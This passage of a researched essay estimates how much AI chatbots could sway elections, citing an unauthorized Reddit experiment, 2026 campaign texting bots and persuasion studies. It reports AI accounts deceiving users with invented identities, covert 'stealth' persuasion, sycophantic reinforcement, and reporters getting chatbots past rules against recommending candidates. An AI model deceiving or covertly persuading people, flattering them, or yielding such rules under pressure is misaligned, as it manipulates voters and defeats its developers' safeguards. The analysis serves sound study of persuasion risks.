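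The secrecy was also a serious ethical breach. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the accounts deceived users with false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team says a researcher checked every comment for harm, but comments with invented trauma evidently passed. The false identities also make the result harder to interpret, because a poster may have been persuaded by a supposed survivor's experience rather than by the argument.

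The university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by that approval but said the principal investigator had received a warning. Reddit made formal legal demands. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the researchers decided not to publish their results. The abstract is therefore the main record of their findings. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented.

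### The 2026 US midterms

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns openly used AI to do what the laboratory models had done. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number were experimenting with chatbots that text voters. Campaigns give the chatbots approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, mostly to learn what voters care about and sometimes to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

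The opt-in problem applies directly to these texts, since voters can ignore them. But the texts also offer an ethical way to measure effects in the field. A campaign could choose at random which numbers to text, then use public records to compare turnout among everyone it texted with turnout among everyone it left out. The texted group would include people who never replied, so the comparison wouldn't be between people willing to talk and everyone else. To measure vote choice, the campaign would still need a survey, which it should present as unrelated to the texts.

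Some voters, several of them undecided, went to a chatbot themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes Lisa Veldran, a retired city council employee in Wisconsin, who asked Google's Gemini for a table comparing the two candidates for governor she was choosing between after another dropped out of the primary. Tyler Black, in Nashville, could find little news about local candidates and used chatbots to look them up. Nobody had to persuade these voters to start a conversation or pay them to concentrate, and they may have heard few competing messages about minor races. A laboratory effect could therefore carry over to them better than to the targets of a covert operation.

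But the chatbot they consulted had no instructions to favour a candidate, so the danger is different. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that a chatbot may select information that reinforces the way a voter already leans, leaving her more confident without having learned much. Adam Johnson, who spent hours discussing his West Virginia ballot with ChatGPT, called it "a people pleaser". Such reinforcement could turn a slight lean into a firm choice, and an experiment that assigns the model a side would miss it.

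Companies' rules against recommending candidates were easy to get around. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated politics.

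Chatbots can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. A study by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, reported by NPR, found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rates varied widely by chatbot. Anthropic, whose Claude did worst on these questions, said the way the researchers accessed Claude may have bypassed some safeguards, but the researchers said Claude's ordinary website gave comparable results.

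Campaigns and covert operators now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat, according to NPR. This could help an operation reach undecided people through a source they trust while they are choosing, which the Russian accounts of 2016 mostly could not do. Researchers at a non-profit found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy websites when users asked about attacks on a candidate.

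To test this route, an evaluator could recruit people who haven't chosen between two little-known candidates and randomly assign them to research the race with a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. She would then ask whom they chose, how sure they are and what they know about both candidates. If the chatbot group is surer than the search group but knows no more, Batista's worry is justified. The evaluator would also need to save every answer and trace its sources, since an operation's page could influence the result even if no participant visited it.

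## Estimating real-world effects from a laboratory result

A laboratory test measures how a conversation affects the people who have it. An election result also depends on how many voters would talk to the model, who they are, and what else they hear before voting. An evaluator can estimate the number of votes by multiplying these quantities together:

votes gained = people reached × share who engage × average effect on vote choice × persistence × (1 − offset)

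The average effect depends on the mix of people who engage:

average effect = (undecided share × effect on undecided people) + (opposed share × effect on opposed people) + (aligned share × effect on aligned people)

| Factor | Definition | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Voters who receive an invitation to talk to the model | Measured, since a campaign knows how many texts it sent |
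| Share who engage | The share of those people who hold a conversation | Measured in a few campaigns, mostly by the companies that ran them |
| Mix of audiences | The undecided, opposed and aligned shares of those who engage | Assumed |
| Effect on vote choice | The change in the share of each audience that would choose the candidate | Measured for opposed and aligned people, as a stated intention; assumed for undecided people |
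| Persistence | The share of that effect that remains on election day | Measured on attitude scales; assumed for vote choice |
| Offset | The share of the remaining effect that opposing messages cancel | Assumed |

### A worked example

Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters and 5% of them talk to its chatbot. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris model raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points, and the evaluator uses this figure for the effect on vote choice. She assumes that 34% of the effect lasts until election day and initially sets the offset to zero.

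1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 people who engage

50,000 × 0.021 = 1,050 changed intentions

1,050 × 0.34 = 357 votes

If opposing messages cancelled half of the remaining effect, the campaign would gain about 180 votes.

Lin and colleagues measured the 34% in the US follow-up, about a month after the conversation, using the preference scale rather than vote choice. Effects on preference and on vote choice can fade at different rates. A voter who moves from 40 to 60 and then slips back to 47 has kept about a third of her movement but is back on her original side of the scale. Another who moves from 49 to 64 and then slips back to 54 has also kept about a third, but his vote has still changed.

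Press reports of the same experiment give a figure that is too high for this estimate. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand as saying that about one in 25 US respondents switched. That figure matches the persuasion rate for the pro-Harris model, a rate that excludes everyone who already planned to vote for Harris. Applying it to all 50,000 people would give 2,000 changed intentions, nearly twice the correct number.

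The 5% engagement rate is probably too high. NPR's *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) gives a reply rate of 5% to 10%, but only 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. One firm told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, before the April 2026 election, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. At that rate, the worked example produces about 64 votes instead of 357.

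The campaign's estimated gain ranges from about eight votes, with pessimistic values for every factor, to 3,100, with optimistic ones. The low estimate uses 0.9% engagement, an effect of 1.2 points (the low end of the confidence interval), 14% persistence and opposition that cancels half the effect. The high estimate uses 10% engagement, an effect of 3.1 points (the high end of the interval), no fading and no opposition. Uncertainty in the laboratory effect accounts for a factor of 2.6 in that range, and engagement accounts for a factor of 11.

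*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

Working backwards from a population result to a persuasion rate also requires an assumption about how many people were exposed. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, estimates a persuasion rate of 0.94% for donations if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have been exposed to it. If it reached only a tenth of them, the rate would be about 9.45%.

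### How the audience changes the margin

Converting a rival's voter changes the margin by two votes, because the rival also loses one, whereas gaining a non-voter changes it by one.

The US results roughly show how the two kinds of gain combine. Trump's share was 2.2 points higher among the pro-Trump model's audience than among the pro-Harris model's. The pro-Trump model raised his share by 1.4 points, so the pro-Harris model must have lowered it by about 0.8. In the worked example, the campaign would therefore gain 1,050 votes and its rival would lose about 400, changing the margin by about 1,450 before any of the effect fades.

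The next calculation keeps the 50,000 people who engage but changes who they are. Its assumptions, all invented, are:

| Audience | Votes gained per 100 people | Where the votes come from | Change in margin per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 6 | Half from the rival, half from non-voters | 9 |
| Opposed | 2 | All from the rival | 4 |
| Aligned | 1 | All from non-voters | 1 |

They give these results before fading or opposing messages:

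| People who engage | Votes gained | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% undecided, 45% opposed, 45% aligned | 975 | 1,575 |
| 60% undecided, 20% opposed, 20% aligned | 2,100 | 3,200 |
| 10% undecided, 80% opposed, 10% aligned | 1,150 | 2,100 |
| 10% undecided, 10% opposed, 80% aligned | 800 | 1,050 |

The mostly opposed audience supplies 44% more votes than the mostly aligned one but changes the margin by twice as much. However, the campaign's own supporters are probably the people most willing to talk to its chatbot. The Wisconsin group targeted undecided voters, but its list of targets doesn't show who replied.

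The undecided audience's large advantage depends on the assumed six votes per 100 people, which nobody has measured, and on the same share of the effect lasting in every group. If 34% of the effect lasted among opposed and aligned people but 15% among undecided people, the final margin would change by about 630 votes with the mostly opposed audience and about 575 with the mostly undecided one.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

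Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Researchers who pay participants to talk to a model measure only acceptance, so Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to measure it and then estimated how much a campaign would have to spend to get people to receive the message.

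The first experiment, in December 2024, recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the policy, or an unrelated video. On a five-point scale that averaged three related questions, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot told some people it was an AI and others that it was a human teacher, but this made no detectable difference to the main result.

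This experiment also shows why the share of an effect that lasts on a scale is a poor guide to the share that lasts on a choice. About 57% of the chatbot's effect on the scale remained after five weeks. When Chen and colleagues recoded the same three answers as support or no support, the average effect fell from about 12 percentage points to 5, so 43% remained. The difference between the two percentages could be due to chance, but using 57% instead of 43% would overstate the lasting effect on support by a third.

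The second experiment, in March 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants and covered three issues.

| Position argued | Chatbot's effect on support (percentage points) | Advertisement's effect (percentage points) | Chatbot's effect on initial opponents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
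| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| For transgender people's choice of toilets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.1 |

Overall, the chatbot and the advertisements were about equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues did not report results for undecided people separately, but the last column gives some indication of them. On tuition fees, the effect was smaller among opponents than in the whole sample, so the average effect among the other participants must have been above 20 points. Existing supporters had almost no room to gain on a measure that counts only support or no support, so people with neutral answers probably moved the most. The minimum wage results fit this pattern, but the transgender results don't. The estimates also have standard errors of about two points.

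#### Cost per persuaded voter

To compare the cost of the two methods, Chen and colleagues divided the price of each exposure by the share of people it would persuade:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure / lasting effect

The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. An invitation that offered no payment cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. One that offered $1 cost $264.35 in total and produced 102. Running the model added about five cents per conversation.

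| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

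The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the effects in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers assumed that the YouTube advertisement would keep 1% of its effect and the chatbot 100%, which they acknowledge could overstate the chatbot's advantage. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It is cheaper than every chatbot method in the table if it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect.

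The term "cost per vote," which Chen and colleagues use, is also not really accurate, because the five-point effect is a change in support for an immigration policy, and a person can come to support the policy without changing her vote.

The chatbot's reach was a bigger problem than its price. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. People wrote nothing in 59% of the conversations they opened. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active US users, enough for 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes, even if the effect were cut to 1% of its original size.

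### The dispute over the size of the threat

Sceptics expect most laboratory effects to disappear in a real election. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably also encounter persuasion in the other, and that whatever first led a person to a belief will tend to lead her back to it. He also expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them.

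Competing messages cancel out only if the two sides are about equally matched. If one campaign's chatbot gains 357 votes and its rival's gains 300, the net effect is 57 votes, although more than 600 people have changed their choice. If the rival has no chatbot, the first campaign may keep most of its gain. According to NPR, experts think Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes heavy Republican losses in the midterms. Those losses are weak evidence about how much chatbots can achieve, because a party can lose for many reasons and advertisements don't converse with voters as chatbots do.

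A field experiment offers the sceptics better evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

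Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. But an altered chatbot can persuade users who haven't agreed to such a conversation, so its small effect could apply to far more people. On the yes-or-no question, stealth persuasion would change more minds in total if fewer than one user in 21 agreed to an open conversation, and the replies to campaign texts suggest that fewer would. If the effect held outside the experiment, a one-point shift among ten million users would change 100,000 people's attitudes on a policy, though not necessarily their votes.

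Those who are more worried point to scale, low cost and better models. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that Rand expects chatbots to be the frontier of campaigning, and that Hackenburg and colleagues warn of a "substantial persuasive advantage to powerful actors". A five-cent chatbot conversation is far cheaper than a canvasser's visit, although finding someone willing to talk costs much more than five cents.

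Newer models have already surpassed the ones Chen and colleagues tested. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements on two issues and found the models more persuasive. This gives more reason to worry about acceptance, but campaigns would still have a problem with reception. If a better model doubled the lasting effect to ten points, the cost per persuaded voter on Prolific would fall from $48 to $24, but the number of people a campaign could reach there would stay the same.

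AI messages could reach voters more easily as more people seek out chatbots themselves. In a Pew survey from October 2026, 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026). The same article describes a Yale study of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users, in which 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study did not test whether the recommendations were biased or changed any votes.

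### The measurement that would decide it

Researchers have not yet measured how offering people a persuasive chatbot during a real, contested election affects their vote. A randomised trial could do this by sending the offer in campaign texts to some voters, then asking both those who were texted and those who weren't how they voted. The difference between the groups would already reflect how many people used the chatbot, the mix of undecided and committed voters, the fading of the effect over time and exposure to opposing messages, so researchers wouldn't have to assume a value for each.

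Such a trial could detect a large effect but not a small one. The gain in the worked example, 357 votes among 1,000,000 people or 0.036 percentage points, would take millions of participants to detect. Detecting a one-point effect would take about 7,800 people per group, if their earlier answers explained 80% of the variation in their final choices. If the trial found nothing close to one point, the most alarming forecasts would look wrong for that kind of chatbot and election.

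A second design could measure smaller effects by randomising people after they reply. Half would talk to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that discusses something unrelated. Detecting the 2.1-point effect would then take about 1,800 people per group under the same assumption. More than 10,000 people replied to the Wisconsin campaign, so it could have run this test if just over a third of them had also completed a survey after the election. Multiplying the result by the engagement rate would give the effect per person texted.

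To measure directly how much competing chatbots offset each other, researchers could offer some voters candidate A's chatbot, some candidate B's, some both and some neither. If people offered both voted like people offered neither, the sceptics would be right that competing persuasion cancels out. If researchers also recorded beforehand how firmly each person preferred a candidate, they could see whether undecided or committed voters were more likely to reply to the chatbots and to change their votes.
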